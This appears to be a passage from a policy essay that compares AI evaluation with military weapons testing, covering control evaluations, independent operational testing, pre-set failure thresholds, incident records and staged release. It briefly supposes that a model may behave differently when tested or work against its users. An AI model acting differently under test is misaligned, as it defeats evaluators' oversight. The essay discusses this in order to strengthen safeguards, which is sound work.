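The calculation works only if the prompts are a fair sample of what the model will face. Khlaaf and Myers West add that a safety claim has to be about a specific use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, success with puzzles cannot show that a model is safe to use for choosing military targets. This objection seems right for military and medical uses, where someone can specify the job, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot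 that people use for almost anything.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also record what happens in use, which most Patriot units could not do. The National Academies committee gives the example of self-driving systems that save data from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. Engineers use the data to find errors and retrain the model.

But many organisations do not use this advantage. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites findings that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems for accuracy and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Of the AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 9% have a plan for surveillance after release.

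Another advantage is that a company that hosts a model can quickly correct it for all its users at once, whereas the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. But a correction cannot undo serious harm that has already happened, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies.

### Reasons to trust them less

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. If it does, being able to repeat trials at low cost is much less of an advantage.

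Pistillo and Stix therefore want agencies to test the safeguards as well as the model. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model may be working against its users, and check whether monitoring and limits on its access would still prevent harm. Pistillo and Stix compare this approach to a second parachute. For the evaluation to be convincing, the people attacking the safeguards must be at least as good at it as the model, and the safeguards must work as well in use as they did in the test. The second condition is another claim of external validity, so control evaluations reduce reliance on the model's good behaviour, but the safeguards still need to be checked in use.

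People also find uses for a model that its testers never considered. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, as an example. Similarly, doctors prescribe drugs for conditions the trials did not cover. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes the side effects of such prescriptions as nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug's release.

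AI models also change after testing, as Patriot's software did during the Gulf War, but developers can update them much more often. Department of Defense guidance calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". A separate Department of Defense guidebook (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small input changes can change the output.

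Finally, it is harder to say what an AI evaluation should measure than what a weapons test should. Everyone agrees that an air-to-air missile should destroy its target, even if they disagree about whether it did. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which looks to clinical trials and aviation for models of oversight, concedes that the right measure for AI is more disputed than medical outcomes or airworthiness standards.

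These differences make a gap between evaluation and use easier to find after release but harder to rule out beforehand. That supports the demand for checks in use, but not discounting evaluation results by a fixed amount. Mukundan and colleagues propose a better rule in their work on AI systems that judge people, for example in hiring. They would let an institution rely on a system only within the scope its evidence supports, and would narrow the permitted use if that evidence failed.

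### Independent operational testing

Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, an agency would first test a model in a controlled environment and then repeat the tests under realistic conditions. These would begin with low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as automating documents. A simpler, trusted model could screen the tested model's output for suspicious behavior. If it flagged any, the testers would stop the test, save the context and run thousands of simulations to see what the tested model might have done next.

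Others put more stress on who does the testing. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends that evaluators be independent of the companies they assess, and that independent researchers and civil society take part alongside government and industry. *The Watchtower Imperative* goes further, arguing that developers cannot ensure safety by evaluating themselves because they have a commercial incentive to release. The industry's own proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), is milder. It recommends an appropriate separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop it. A separate team inside a company may be honest, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

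The Ault team's figures suggest that this kind of testing would probably have exposed the Sparrow's faults before the war. It did expose PAC-3's faults before 2003, but it would not have predicted how quickly Russian jamming would defeat Excalibur.

Operational testing is expensive because it requires expert staff, realistic tasks and access to the model. It can also cause delay, which was one of Hegseth's complaints about the Pentagon's test office. That objection is weak in the F-4C's case, because the Air Force had plenty of time for better tests. It is stronger for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, so a long operational test could end after the model is out of date.

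Copying the military's procedure exactly would be a mistake. The National Academies committee found that the traditional separation between developmental and operational testing fails for AI, which needs testing throughout its life. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Defense Department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs constant updates. Pistillo and Stix partly address this problem by letting a model move back and forth between developmental and operational testing.

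### Scoring rules fixed in advance

Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to decide before testing how many failures they will accept. The agencies would write this limit into the test plan, along with the number of tests, the hours of red teaming, and the testers' experience and access. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers with published safety frameworks already specify in advance which dangerous capabilities would require safeguards.

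The number of tests matters as much as the limit on failures. Suppose a 1% failure rate is considered acceptable, so a plan allows up to ten failures in 1,000 tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would still pass about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.9% would fail about 29% of the time.

A fixed rule for what counted as success would have made the Army's claims for Patriot easier to judge, because the definition kept changing. But a rule is useful only if people follow it, and the Air Force approved the AIM-9J for combat before the missile had finished its acceptance tests, which it narrowly failed. The rule also has to be a good one, and the AIM-9J's allowed the missile to miss by too much for its warhead to be effective.

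*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that developers keep revising their measures with testers and military users, because a technical score may not match performance in operations. Evaluators can reduce the conflict between this advice and fixed rules by reporting the result under the original rule, then explaining any new rule and giving that result too. METR did something similar when it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

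Writing the rule takes little work or time, but applying it causes delay when a useful model narrowly fails, as the AIM-9J did. Pistillo and Stix think the science is too immature for a precise threshold and would use the limits to identify clearly intolerable results. This reduces needless delays, but it also makes it easier for an impatient agency to excuse a bad result.

### Recording early use

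In 2024, after almost two years of discussion, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI. The practices, summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), include collecting data while a system is in operation and considering international standards for investigating serious incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points to civil aviation, where organisations must report certain incidents and share the information with each other.

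Better records would have helped most with Patriot, whose success rate could not be established because data were missing. They might also have stopped a false story at the start. Defense One (2023) describes the Scud that Patriot supposedly destroyed on 18 January 1991 as a "phantom", yet missile-defence lobbyists still cite the interception. Where crews did keep records, Israeli data revealed the clock fault before the Dhahran attack, and Ukrainian data showed how far Excalibur's hit rate had fallen.

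To check an evaluation, the developer also has to keep its original forecast and score real cases the same way it scored the test cases. Outsiders need access to the results, or they must take the developer's word for them, as they did with the Army's secret scores. But chatbot conversations may contain medical or business secrets, so a developer can't just publish them. It could let independent auditors examine a sample with identifying details removed, though this would cost money and sacrifice some privacy.

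Recording delays a release less than the other practices do, because most of the work happens after release. Adding recording to a working system can be risky, though, and American commanders in the Gulf refused external recorders for fear of shutting Patriot down. The more serious limitation is that the first people to encounter a fault may be harmed by it.

### Staged release

A staged release limits how many people encounter a new fault. The Breaking Defense article recommends the test pilots' method of "envelope expansion", starting well inside an aircraft's expected limits and approaching them gradually. Pistillo and Stix similarly propose moving a model gradually from low-stakes to more sensitive work. The Frontier Model Forum discusses early controlled deployments, and *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* points to the staged tests that new medicines go through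 before release.

Running one Patriot battery continuously for several days before wider deployment could have exposed the clock fault away from the war. Staged deployment would have helped less with Excalibur, whose early results were good. Small-scale use can even help the enemy, as when an unexploded Sidewinder reportedly gave Soviet engineers a missile to copy.

An early stage can give false reassurance for the same reason. If 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 30,000 of 100 million users would have a serious incident. If the first users are trusted customers, their record is also poor evidence of how criminals would use the model. Each new stage therefore needs its own tests, especially when the users or their permissions change.

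The objection about delay is strongest here, because people outside the first group have to wait for a model that might help them. Sometimes waiting is clearly worse. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Army was right to send PAC-2 before testing was finished, since the alternative was a Patriot missile less suited to Scuds. During a wave of cyberattacks, a developer could make a similar case for the early release of a tool that protects computers.

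Most releases are not emergencies, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that rushing unreliable AI into defence could itself weaken national security. A staged release is slower than an immediate release to everyone, but it lets some people benefit sooner than waiting for tests that could settle every doubt. Their experience also provides evidence that tests before release could not.
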